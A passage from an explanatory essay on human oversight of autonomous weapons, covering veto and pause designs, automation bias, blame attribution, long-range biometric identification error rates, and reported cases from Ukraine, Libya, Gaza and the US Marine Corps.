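| The operator decides to cancel after 8 seconds | The truck has already exploded | The truck is safe |
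| The operator never notices the warning | The attack goes ahead | The attack stays paused |
| The warning was false | The attack goes ahead on time | The attack is late, and the target may escape |
| The supervisory AI detects nothing | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead |

With the pause, a slow operator causes the army to miss a target rather than kill civilians. The operator can also ask a colleague or watch the truck for another minute. American policy offers a precedent. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, note that under the 2012 directive, a weapon that could not complete an attack as its operator intended should stop or seek further input from the operator.

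The pause protects civilians only if operators think before they release an attack. Suppose false alarms have worn down an operator, who now releases 90% of paused attacks without looking closely. In the example of 1,000 decisions, this operator releases about 16 of the 18 unlawful attacks that the better supervisor flags. With the 2 that the supervisor misses, about 18 unlawful attacks go ahead, compared with 20 if there were no supervision. Firlej and Taeihagh report that American diplomats have said an operator who approves a weapon's recommendations by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment".

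Pausing also increases the importance of whoever decides when the supervisor should pause. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue that when AI agents act too often for anyone to review each step, people have to decide in advance what the rules are and when to call a human, then inspect the results and improve the rules. They say the people who set the rules must answer for what happens, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

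They write about AI agents in general, including a program that answers a researcher's email. If their view were applied to the drone, the officer who set the pause threshold would have to explain to the families why their truck fell below it. That demand is reasonable because the officer had days to think and the operator had seconds. It would not by itself justify punishing an officer who had chosen the threshold carefully.

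### How people divide blame

The choice between a veto and a pause may also affect whom people blame. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research that consistently finds people blame someone less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, even when the results are the same. An operator who did not veto the drone's attack might therefore get more sympathy than one who approved a paused attack, although both had seen the same families on the screen.

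People also seem to notice when a machine contributes more than they do. Douer and Meyer asked participants to rate how much they had relied on the machine and whether a human remained responsible when using it. Across two experiments, these ratings closely followed the shares the model predicted, so participants felt less responsible when they worked with a machine much better than themselves. Horowitz and Kahn cite a different finding by Chong and colleagues, that people often blamed themselves for an AI's poor performance and kept relying on it.

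*Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on whether safety restrictions reduce an overseer's responsibility. Participants had help from a simulated AI that was always right about which actions were safe. It either let them choose among six actions or greyed out the unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one. The dilemma is that restrictions can prevent accidents, but people employ human overseers partly so that someone is genuinely responsible, and a person with one option has nothing to decide.

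The drone presents the same dilemma. If the supervisory AI blocked attacks and nobody could override it, civilians would be safer from the operator's mistakes, but the operator would have no decision to answer for.

Investigators need a way to assess one person's part in one attack, which an average can't provide. Douer and Meyer describe an older formula for this, the counterfactual pivotality model. It gives a person's causal responsibility as

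$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice could decide the outcome. An operator with a clear warning, enough time and a working link could have saved the truck alone, so $N$ is 0 and the responsibility is 1. If the warning came too late, one thing would have to change and the responsibility is 1/2. If the enemy had also jammed the link, it is 1/3.

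These figures are useful for comparing causes but would be a poor guide to punishment, because an operator who could do nothing still gets a third. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), Douer and Meyer offer their own measures for past events, including two for a single interaction. They find that the human's responsibility depends on the system's design and reliability, the person's role and authority, and chance. An investigator who considered all of these factors would at least have to look beyond the operator's reaction.

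Douer and Meyer's participants worked with a machine but had no commander, so their ratings can't show whether the public would blame the officer who launched the drone or turn the operator into a moral crumple zone. To test that, researchers could describe the truck attack to a large group, vary only the length of the warning, and ask participants to divide the blame between the operator, the commander and the supervisory AI's developer. If the operator's share was about the same with a four-second warning as with a two-minute one, Elish's worry would be well founded.

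### From the laboratory to combat

The students and cadets were not under fire, and their mistakes killed no one. Fear and exhaustion could make real operators perform worse, but people may also take more care over a truck full of passengers than over a rectangle on a screen. The laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate how well real operators perform.

Errors were also much more common in the experiments than they should be with a working weapon. In the factory task, 40% of the parts were defective, and in the aircraft surveys about half of the advice was wrong. If only 2% of attacks are unlawful, operators have less reason to expect a problem. The students learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas an operator may never find out who was in a truck the weapon destroyed.

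The cadets are the closest to real operators, but they are future officers with little or no combat experience. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, members of other branches of the armed forces, and officers later in their careers.

The students did best when they and the machine were equally good and had separate information, so it might help to give the operator a second sensor or a colleague who can see the road. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people think critically and check the machine's output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so adding text to a warning does not always help.

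Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotating overseers before they tire, and training them to recognise fatigue. Gaube and colleagues would add people who look for patterns over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned or retrained. They might notice that the supervisory AI kept missing farm lorries, which an operator handling one warning at a time could overlook. These proposals are sensible, but neither paper tests them.

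An army could test its operators before it deployed the drones. It could show them recorded video of military and civilian trucks, with the same delays, false alarms and number of drones they would face in war, and count how often they stopped an attack on civilians in time. The results would show how much warning operators need before the army can fairly hold them responsible.

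## Tests of biometric identification at a distance

Researchers have also tested how well machines recognise people from a distance. Biometrics are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, fingerprints or gait, used to identify them. Two uses come up in the debate about autonomous weapons. A weapon could use biometrics to check that its target is the person its commander chose. An army could also use them on its own operators, to confirm who authorised an attack and whether that person was paying attention.

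The drone in the truck case was looking for vehicles, so it didn't need to identify anyone. Suppose the army now gives a drone photographs of ten enemy officers and sends it to find and attack them in a town. Somebody has chosen these ten people by name, which seems to remove the main source of the responsibility gap, but only if the drone attacks the right people.

### Matches, false positives and misses

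Recognition software compares images and scores how alike the people in them are. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. Verification compares one person with one claimed identity, as a phone does before it unlocks, while a search compares one person with everyone on a list. The drone over the town has to search, and almost nobody it sees will be on its list, so the software must also be able to report no match.

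Face recognition software makes a false positive when it matches someone to another person's name, and a miss when it fails to recognise someone who is on the list. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) explains how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, counts these errors. In one example, the software gives a woman's correct name a score of 4.498 and the next name 1.616. The search finds her if the threshold for a match is 4, but misses her if it is 4.6. Raising the threshold causes more misses and lowering it causes more false positives, so a miss rate means little without the false positive rate.

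Longer lists also cause more false positives. If each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false match and the errors are independent, the chance that a search of $N$ names wrongly matches a passer-by is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^N$$

For ten names, this is about 1%. For 559 names, the average list size in one of NIST's tests, it is about 43%. An army that kept adding names to its list would have to raise the threshold and accept more misses.

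### The BRIAR programme

Much of the evidence on recognising people from drones comes from Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR), a programme started in 2021 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. According to IARPA's *Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range* (2025), the aim is to recognise people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, and from watchtowers and drones. The intended uses include counterterrorism, border security and protecting military forces, but not choosing targets for weapons.

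Faces are harder to recognise at a distance because they shrink to a few pixels. Air at different temperatures also bends light differently, so a distant face shimmers and blurs. A camera high above someone may see mostly hair or a hat. The BRIAR data include video from up to 1,000 metres away and from drones up to 400 metres high.

Michigan State University leads the team behind FarSight, one of two systems that reached the programme's final phase. FarSight combines face, gait and body shape, which helps when one of the three is hard to see. In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) tested it on 424 people in video taken from long distances or steep angles. They also ran the version from *FarSight* (2023) on the same videos.

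| Task | 2023 version, face visible | 2025 version, face visible | 2025 version, no usable face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: right person accepted, with 0.1% false matches | 48.7% | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| Right person among the top 20 candidates | 77.7% | 95.5% | 91.0% |
| Search: listed person missed, with 1% false positives | 79.2% | 44.9% | 69.3% |

The 95.5% is the easiest of these figures to misuse. It comes from a test in which the person is always on the list, and a search counts as a success if the right name is anywhere in the top 20. That could be very useful to an analyst with time to look through 20 photographs. A drone looking for ten officers would be doing the task in the last row of the table, where the 2025 version missed almost half of the people it should have found, even with their faces visible.

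NIST's evaluation, which covers faces only, gave a better result. Liu and colleagues report that FarSight missed 32% of people at 1% false positives, while the other BRIAR team's system missed 54% and two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. A result from NIST is more convincing than a developer's own. But NIST used a different list, which Liu and colleagues say often improves results because it includes high-quality pictures like police mugshots. An army may have only an old or blurred photograph of an enemy officer.

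In another NIST test, which used cooperative people and a long lens, Hom and colleagues found that recognition was possible at 300 metres even in very turbulent air, but that accuracy fell significantly from 650 metres onward.

A weapon might also need to detect whether a face is real. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (Igene, Chowdhury et al., 2026) tested whether four programs could distinguish uncovered real faces, partly covered real faces, and false faces such as masks at distances from 1 to 100 metres. With a good camera and a telephoto lens, every program was at least 94% accurate at every distance. With a phone camera, the best program was still 93% accurate at 100 metres, but the worst was only 65% accurate at 75 metres. Camera quality therefore matters as well as distance, though the two cameras differed in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive. The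 programs' most common error was classifying a real, uncovered face as a covered one.

### From a marked square to a battlefield

BRIAR's conditions are difficult but differ from those of a war. *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* (Jager, Cornett and colleagues, 2025) describes how Oak Ridge National Laboratory collected two rounds of the data. Volunteers stood or walked inside a marked square of 10 by 10 metres, pretended to use a phone, stacked boxes and passed a backpack around. In Illinois in January, snow and cold damaged some of the cameras. Some volunteers also walked through an indoor mock street with a parked car and a market stall. The volunteers overwhelmingly described themselves as white, so the results may not hold for other populations. They had also consented to take part, whereas enemy officers would not pose for good reference photographs, and many would try to avoid being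 recognised.

*Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024) describes a mismatch between test results and real-world performance as an increasingly common problem in biometrics. A drone would also have to find people before it could recognise them. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one standard detection program's performance fell by 50% when researchers used it on pictures taken by drones instead of pictures taken on the ground.

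They also describe Gorgon Stare, an American surveillance system that could watch a 10 by 10 kilometre area from an altitude of 7 kilometres. Each pixel covered about 15 centimetres of ground, roughly the width of a face. Such a camera can follow someone across a city but cannot recognise them. Liu and colleagues counted a face as visible only if the head was at least 20 pixels high, so a drone would have to zoom in or fly closer, and would then see far fewer people at once.

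FarSight also needs a lot of computing power. It processed about seven frames of high-definition video a second on server hardware that a small drone could not easily carry. If the drone sent its video to a server instead, jamming would stop the recognition as well as the override.

Between NIST's 2015 and 2024 evaluations, the best miss rate on video from an airport concourse fell from 35% to 5%. An argument against biometric targeting that relies only on today's miss rates could therefore soon be out of date.

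### Ten officers among 10,000 people

Suppose all ten officers are in the town, along with 10,000 people who are not on the list. The drone scans everyone once, with a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 40%. These rates are hypothetical but not far from FarSight's.

The drone correctly matches 6 of the 10 officers. It also wrongly matches 1% of the other 10,000 people, which is 100. The share of matches that are correct is

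$$\frac{6}{6 + 100} \approx 0.057$$

About 6% of the matches are correct, even though the software correctly finds no match for 99% of the people who are not on the list. Those people outnumber the officers by a thousand to one, so even a 1% error rate produces many more wrong matches than right ones.

As with the drone on the two roads, the result depends heavily on who is there. If the drone scanned a barracks that held the ten officers and 90 other people, it would make only 0.9 wrong matches on average, and 87% of its matches would be correct. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) notes that uses of face recognition differ in how likely a person is to be on the list, whether a human reviews the matches, and how serious an error is. A wrong match is less serious in a shop looking for thieves than in a drone strike, because the shop can apologise to the customer.

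A supervisory AI could check each match before the drone attacked. The table compares this with just raising the threshold, assuming that would cut false positives to 0.1% and increase misses to 60%.

| Check | Wrong matches | Officers found | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| One system with a higher threshold | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| Two systems with independent errors | 1 | 3.6 | 78% |
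| Two systems that make the same errors | 100 | 6 | 6% |

A second system with independent errors is a great improvement, but someone who closely resembles one of the officers may fool both. Looking again a minute later may fail for the same reason.

A human could also review the matches. With one system, the operator would have to reject 100 wrong matches out of 106. Automation bias makes that difficult, especially if the operator sees only the same blurred face that the system matched.

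If the drone correctly finds an officer and kills him, investigators can find out who put his name on the list. If it kills one of the 100 other people, nobody chose that person as a target, just as nobody chose the families in the truck. But a commander who knew the error rates and the size of the town could have worked out the 6% in a minute. Sending the drone anyway, with no further check, would be very hard to defend as a reasonable risk.

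### What a correct match leaves open

Even a correct match shows only who somebody is. IHL generally permits attacks on enemy soldiers at any time, including when they are asleep or unarmed. But Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly shows an intention to surrender, or is too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. IHL also protects military medical staff and chaplains. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

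Suppose the drone correctly recognises one of the ten officers, who is lying beside a wrecked car with both legs broken. Attacking him would be a serious crime if the person responsible knew his condition. Recognition software gives a name and a score, and both would be the same if he were directing artillery or walking towards enemy lines with his hands up. A different program would have to recognise surrender and injury, and FarSight's results are no evidence of how well it would do so.

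The list may also be wrong or out of date. If an intelligence officer attached an aid worker's photograph to an enemy commander's name, the drone could correctly identify the person in the photograph and kill an aid worker. If one of the ten left the army a year ago and now drives a taxi, he is a civilian. In these cases, investigators should at least be able to find out who made the list, what they knew, and whether anyone checked it. A match gives no information about the people nearby, so someone still has to judge whether the expected harm to them would be excessive.

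Biometric identification can help only with the small number of people an army is looking for individually. Most soldiers are not on any list, and the law permits attacks on them because they belong to the enemy's armed forces. To attack them, a weapon would have to recognise that they are soldiers, perhaps by their uniforms or rifles.

### Weapons aimed at people

In 2021 the ICRC called on states to ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people. Its ethical objection is that these weapons replace a human decision about someone's life with a sensor reading and a calculation. Its legal objection is that whether the law protects a person depends on their actions and surroundings, which can change in seconds. For example, a soldier can become protected by raising both hands to surrender, whereas a tank is a military objective by its nature.

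For weapons aimed at objects, the ICRC proposed limits instead of a ban, such as allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature and only where no civilians are present. The drone that targeted trucks on a road used by refugees would have violated those limits.

The best reply is that identification could spare civilians. Suppose that drone had been allowed to attack a truck only if it recognised one of ten enemy officers inside. With a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, the chance of wrongly matching at least one of the nine refugees would have been

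$$1 - 0.99^9 \approx 0.086$$

The families would have survived about 91% of the time. If a canvas cover had hidden their faces, the drone would have had no match and no permission to attack.

The same error rate gives 100 wrong matches in the town but makes the people in the truck much safer. The truck drone was going to attack anyway, so requiring a match could only prevent attacks, whereas in the town a match starts an attack. Identification therefore protects civilians when an army adds it to rules that are already strict enough, or uses it in place of a cruder test such as vehicle type. But it endangers them if it encourages the army to send armed drones into places where it would not otherwise have attacked.

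This reply addresses only part of the ICRC's case. A drone that reliably recognised the ten officers would kill fewer bystanders, but it could still kill an officer who was trying to surrender, and the ethical objection applies to soldiers as well as civilians. Having a human approve each attack would address both objections better, provided that the human had time to see what the officer was doing. A four-second veto window would be too short, since the operator would have to check the officer's identity, look for signs of surrender or injury, and notice anyone standing nearby.

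### Identifying and monitoring the operator

Operators are much easier to identify than targets because they sit close to the camera and want it to recognise them. In NIST's 2024 tests with video from a boarding gate, the best miss rate rounded to zero. Igene and colleagues' programs were between 94.5% and 99.9% accurate at 1 metre, so a similar check could usually detect whether a real person was at the desk.

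Biometric identification would strengthen several of the design proposals. Arkin's program has the operator accept responsibility for a mission by typing a name, which anyone can do. A fingerprint or face scan at the moment of approval would be good evidence that a particular officer released the attack, rather than someone using a borrowed password. Repeated scans could show that the same person stayed at the desk for the whole shift. The scans would not show that the officer had read the warning, agreed with the decision or felt free to refuse an order.

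An eye tracker can record that an operator's eyes were closed, or on a different screen, when the warning about the truck appeared. It can also record that the operator looked at the mattresses on the truck's roof for a second and a half, but not whether the operator noticed them, because people can look straight at something without noticing it. In an experiment published in 2013, the psychologist Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for signs of cancer and put a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

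Heart rate is even harder to interpret. A sudden rise could mean that the operator had recognised the families, but it could also come from surprise, fear of a superior or caffeine. A steady heartbeat could come from indifference, experience or not having noticed anything. Heart rates also vary so much between people that investigators would need a record of this operator's normal rate.

These signals are therefore better evidence of inattention than of judgement. An operator whose eyes were closed for a full minute could not have been checking the screen, but one who was looking at it may or may not have understood what it showed. A court deciding whether the operator knew about the families would still need other evidence. Actions such as zooming in on the roof, asking a colleague for a second opinion or saying aloud that there were children in the truck could be more informative. An army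 could also have operators record what they think a vehicle is before they see the AI's label. That would take more than four seconds, but it would give operators time to make a judgement and produce evidence of it.

The signals may be more useful during a shift than in a trial. If an eye tracker detected that the operator had fallen asleep, the supervisory AI could pause every attack and wake a replacement. Used only for investigations, the same equipment could help make the operator a moral crumple zone, because the army would have a second-by-second record of the operator's eyes and perhaps none of the commander's decisions. To judge everyone's part, investigators would also need to know who put each name on the list, who set the matching threshold, and what error rates those people had seen.

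## Field reports on remote supervision in current wars

In Ukraine, drone operators often lose the video shortly before impact, so many drones now finish the attack by themselves. An eye tracker is little use once the operator has no video to watch. Soldiers have explained how they use these drones, so the evidence for this kind of autonomous attack is the strongest from current wars. Reports of weapons that choose their own targets rest on weaker evidence, such as advertisements, statements by one side's officials and a few lines from a UN panel.

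Campaigners have been more confident. In a joint statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) published in November, an Amnesty International director said that autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat" and that reports of their deployment were growing. The statement doesn't name a weapon or an attack.

### How Ukrainian drones finish an attack

El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment. He explained a function called "target lock". The operator finds a target on the video and marks it, and software then follows it in the camera's images and steers towards it. If Russian jamming cuts the video or the command link, the drone continues towards the marked target.

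The link can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a strike drone, communicates through Starlink satellites, and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from them. The operator may therefore lose contact just as the camera gets close enough to show who is standing beside the target.

In the same interview, as relayed by UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, Zhluktenko said that every system now on the battlefield still keeps a human largely in the loop. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, also reported in June that people still flew the drones manually and neural networks steered only the last stretch. Zhluktenko can't know how every unit uses its drones, and his army benefits if people believe humans remain in charge, but a soldier's account of a routine tool is still much better evidence than a brochure.

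Some Ukrainian claims describe more autonomy than target lock. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian airbases in trucks and said that they hit 41 aircraft. UNIAN reports Ukraine's claim that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and activated their warheads automatically when they detected targets. If so, people chose the airbases and the kind of target, but software may have determined which aircraft to hit. Those drones would arguably meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, although searching for a bomber parked on a military airfield is much safer than searching for a truck on a public road.

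The Ukrainian news agency UNN interviewed experts for *Without GPS and constant communication*. One described a drone that the operator guides to an area and that searches for its target alone if it loses contact. The article also includes a comment that AI selects and recognises targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian drone units show publicly. If so, these drones would be the closest real counterpart to the one in the truck case, which was also hunting supply vehicles. However, the comment seems to be inferred from published strikes, and a video of a drone hitting a truck doesn't show whether a person or a program picked the truck.

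The evidence about Russian drones is thinner. Two recent reports both rely on Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence ministry. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports his warning that Geran drones can now navigate using stored images of the terrain. Autonomous navigation doesn't mean the drones choose what to attack.

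Beskrestnov's other report concerns the Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone. According to *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026), one hit a Ukrainian facility, and its wreck contained a camera and a computer but not the usual control antenna. Beskrestnov predicted that target acquisition and attack "will become fully autonomous". The wreck suggests that nobody could have cancelled the attack in its last seconds. But the drone may not have chosen its target, because someone could have picked the facility before launch.

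### Whether choosing the target counts as supervision

An operator who marks a tank has chosen that tank, even if the link fails a second later. Under American policy, the drone would count as semi-autonomous because it attacks only an individual target that a person selected. Responsibility is therefore much easier to assign than in the truck case.

An operator who chooses a target but has no link to the drone can't supervise the attack, though, because they receive no new information to react to. How much this matters depends on how long the drone flies without a link. The table is based on a drone speed of 120 kilometres an hour. The first two distances are invented. The third, 200 kilometres, comes from one of UNN's experts, who discussed a drone flying that far by itself and warned that errors along the way could endanger civilians.

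| Distance left when the link fails | Time without a human view | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| 150 metres | 4.5 seconds | Someone steps out from behind the tank |
| 1 kilometre | 30 seconds | A car stops next to the tank |
| 200 kilometres | 100 minutes | Refugees fill a road that was empty |

In the first case, the drone resembles a shell or an ordinary guided missile, and the operator's last look is probably a good basis for the attack. In the third case, the human plans the attack and has to guess what the drone will meet. An army would be misleading if it reported both as attacks under human supervision just because a person took part in each.

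Without a link, the operator can't carry out the duty to cancel a mistaken attack. Operators who know that the link often fails before impact also know that marking the target may be their last real decision, so they should make their checks before marking it. An army that trained its operators to mark quickly and cancel later would be relying on a link that it expected to fail.

The software's lock can also shift from one object to another. Suppose the operator marks a tank, smoke hides it for a moment, and the software locks onto a passing ambulance, which nobody chose as a target. To discover this, investigators would need both the image showing the operator's mark and pictures of what the drone hit.

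Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish weapons that choose a final target within tight limits set beforehand from those that become autonomous only if the link fails. They describe the second kind of autonomy as a "fail-safe" that lets the mission succeed. By contrast, a fail-safe in the design proposals makes the weapon break off. Armies have a strong reason to prefer a drone that continues, because if drones withdrew whenever they lost contact, the enemy could protect anything by jamming.

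An army could compromise by letting a drone continue only if a person marked the target within, say, the last ten seconds. A supervisory AI on board could also keep checking the target without a link, but none of these reports mentions one. The autonomy they describe mostly helps drones complete attacks, while AI supervision with human override depends on systems that can stop an attack.

### Many drones and very little time

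Unlike enemy jamming, the number of drones each person supervises is an army's own choice. UNIAN reports that Ukraine, whose army is smaller than Russia's, sees autonomy as a way to reduce the number of decisions each operator makes and perhaps let one person control many systems. UNIAN gives no figure, so it isn't clear how many drones one operator handles in combat today.

Manufacturers are also developing swarms. STM, a Turkish defence company, says its drones can share and prioritise targets and carry out coordinated attacks autonomously, and that they scored direct hits in a test with live ammunition. An operator watching such a swarm would have to follow both how the drones divided the targets among themselves and what each one was attacking, and a successful test doesn't show that anyone could do this.

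Speed makes the problem worse. UNN reports that software takes over when distance, or the need to react within fractions of a second, prevents the operator from fully controlling a strike. Training would not let someone judge in half a second whether a truck is a valid target. Wood and colleagues expect that as combat speeds up, armies may see the human operator as a bottleneck and reduce what the operator can do.

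### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report of drones hunting soldiers without a data link came from a UN panel of experts in March 2021. It described an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. In a passage reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel added that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without needing a data connection.

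The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. The panel doesn't make clear which weapon carried out which attack. It says the autonomous weapons didn't require a connection, but not whether they had one at the time. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel's report does not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

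Journalists may also have read too much into the panel's mention of "significant casualties". An article from The Verge, which Rešlová reprints, applies this phrase to Haftar's forces in general. In the panel's text, the phrase directly follows a reference to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems. Howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use, so even a reliable count of the dead wouldn't show how many people the Kargu-2 killed.

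Turkish officials deny that the drone attacked autonomously. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as saying that Turkey could field such a capability but that its forces never attack a target they haven't identified with complete certainty. According to EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive said the Kargu-2 needs "a manual operator pressing a button". Pressing the button could mean approving a particular target or just launching the drone.

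STM had made more ambitious claims in its advertising, which The Verge quotes as describing algorithms on board the Kargu-2 that can respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." A manufacturer may want buyers to think its drone works by itself and journalists to think a person controls it, so neither the advertisement nor the denial establishes what happened in Libya.

Witnesses probably couldn't have told whether the Kargu-2s were acting autonomously either. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that an autonomous drone looks just like any other. The Kargu-2s may only have locked onto targets and followed them, as Ukrainian drones do now. Even taking a drone apart wouldn't always show what it could do.

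Proof that the drones chose their own targets wouldn't show that the attacks were unlawful, because retreating soldiers who haven't surrendered remain lawful targets. The drones' autonomy would matter a great deal if a soldier had tried to surrender, because a drone without a link to an operator might not have recognised the attempt, and nobody could have called it off.

### Approving targets in Gaza and Iran

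In other reported cases, the operator has a working link and must approve every attack, but may not examine the target properly. Wood and colleagues describe two Israeli programs used in the war in Gaza. Lavender is a database of people that scores each person's likelihood of being a threat, based on phone and message records, social media connections and frequent changes of address. It flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Gospel uses drone footage, intercepted communications and other surveillance to suggest buildings and infrastructure as targets.

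Neither program is an autonomous weapon, because people decide whether to attack. Most public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that one officer had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. Abraham's sources also said they knew the program was wrong about roughly one person in ten.

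Israel gives a very different account, saying that a human must always approve an attack and comparing the software to a glorified Excel sheet. The Israeli military also told reporters that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. Both accounts could be true, since an army can require a careful check and still give people far too little time for it. Records of when each target appeared on an officer's screen and when the officer approved it would help settle the matter, but the military holds them.

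Lavender's reviewers had 20 seconds, compared with four in the truck case, but they had to judge whether a man's calls and contacts showed that he belonged to an armed group. Nobody can check months of phone records in that time. The drone's operator had to judge something visible, and a few seconds of video can reveal mattresses on a truck.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift. If a tenth of those names were wrong and the officer caught none of them, 144 people would be on the list by mistake. At ten minutes per name, the same officer would get through only 48. Officers reviewing names in a database don't have to decide within seconds, as they would if a drone were about to hit a truck. If reviewers really spent only 20 seconds on each name, the officers who set that pace should answer for it before the reviewers do.

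The American Maven Smart System does far more than targeting. JURIST quotes a description of it as "connective tissue" between operators, sensors, weapons platforms and algorithms, and notes that it isn't tied to particular hardware. Louis Mosley of Palantir, which built Maven, has called it "instrumental" to the American war effort in Iran. That is a seller's opinion of the system's usefulness, and it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the targets.

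In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the American command for the Middle East, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked what the algorithms produced. This agrees with the Pentagon's later statement that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Neither statement includes how long the checks took or how many suggestions people rejected. Rejecting one suggestion in five would be some evidence that reviewers were exercising judgement, but a rate of one in 5,000 would mean either that the software was extremely accurate or that reviewers had stopped checking its suggestions.

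A reviewer also depends on what the system displays. Wood and colleagues warn that the way software presents a recommendation can lead people to accept it, even when the decision is entirely theirs. Suppose an officer approved an attack after Maven displayed a vehicle, a confidence score and a map, but not a second drone's video of children climbing aboard. A prosecutor would not have to rely on an omission, because the officer approved the attack, but the officer might honestly have believed that the target was military.

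The reports from Ukraine and Gaza describe almost opposite weaknesses. With target lock, a person chooses the target but may be unable to stop the attack. Officers reviewing Lavender's suggestions could stop an attack, but some may have had little part in choosing the target.

### Guns with the operator close by

For decades, armies have used autonomous defensive guns such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper to shoot down incoming projectiles, with much less controversy. Kayser and Pletsch (2023) give three reasons in *Increasing complexity*. The guns stay in one position, so their users know roughly where they will fire. The users are nearby and can notice if something changes. The targets are also simple, since few other things in the sky look like an incoming missile. Fatal mistakes still happen with such weapons, as when American Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

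In July 2026, the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, a robotic mount that aims a machine gun at drones. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) reports that the Bullfrog will join an air defence system carried on two vehicles. The manufacturer, Allen Control Systems, calls it an autonomous weapon and says the US Army and Navy already deploy it. The announcement doesn't describe any use in combat.

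The Bullfrog in its current form doesn't seem to be autonomous under the American definition. According to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people*, the system finds and tracks a target, then prompts an operator to authorize firing. Mathews (2025) likewise wrote in Fortune that software aims the gun and a human shoots. Unlike the drone in the truck case, a Bullfrog doesn't fire if its operator does nothing.

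The operator still has to be quick, because a drone flying at 50 metres a second would cover the gun's effective range of 800 metres in 16 seconds. Suppose the operator needs 7 seconds to notice and judge each target, as in the earlier time budget.

| Drones arriving together | Time needed to approve them all | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 2 | 14 seconds | 16 seconds |
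| 3 | 21 seconds | 16 seconds |

The third drone would get through unless the Bullfrog detected it well before it came into range, so Marines under attack would have good reason to want a gun that fires without human approval. Allowing this against drones in an empty sky would be far easier to defend than letting a drone attack trucks on a public road, because the gun protects people from an immediate threat and its targets usually have no civilians aboard.

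That argument doesn't apply to targets on the ground. TechSpot reports that the company's footage shows the Bullfrog switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground, and that the system can track people. The company replied that it has "robust software protections" against engaging people or other targets fully autonomously. They are the closest thing to a supervisory AI in these reports, though they may just be a fixed rule. An update that removed these protections would call for a new weapons review.

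The Bullfrog also shows why having the operator close by isn't enough. According to Breaking Defense's *Marine Corps selects new robotic weapon system for L-MADIS integration* (2026), it can fire 850 rounds a minute, about 14 a second. A Marine beside the gun doesn't rely on a long-distance link that the enemy could jam, and may see the target directly. But if the gun were mistakenly aimed at a person in a crowd, the Marine would have to notice before approving fire, because stopping it after even one second would be too late.

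### What the reports leave out

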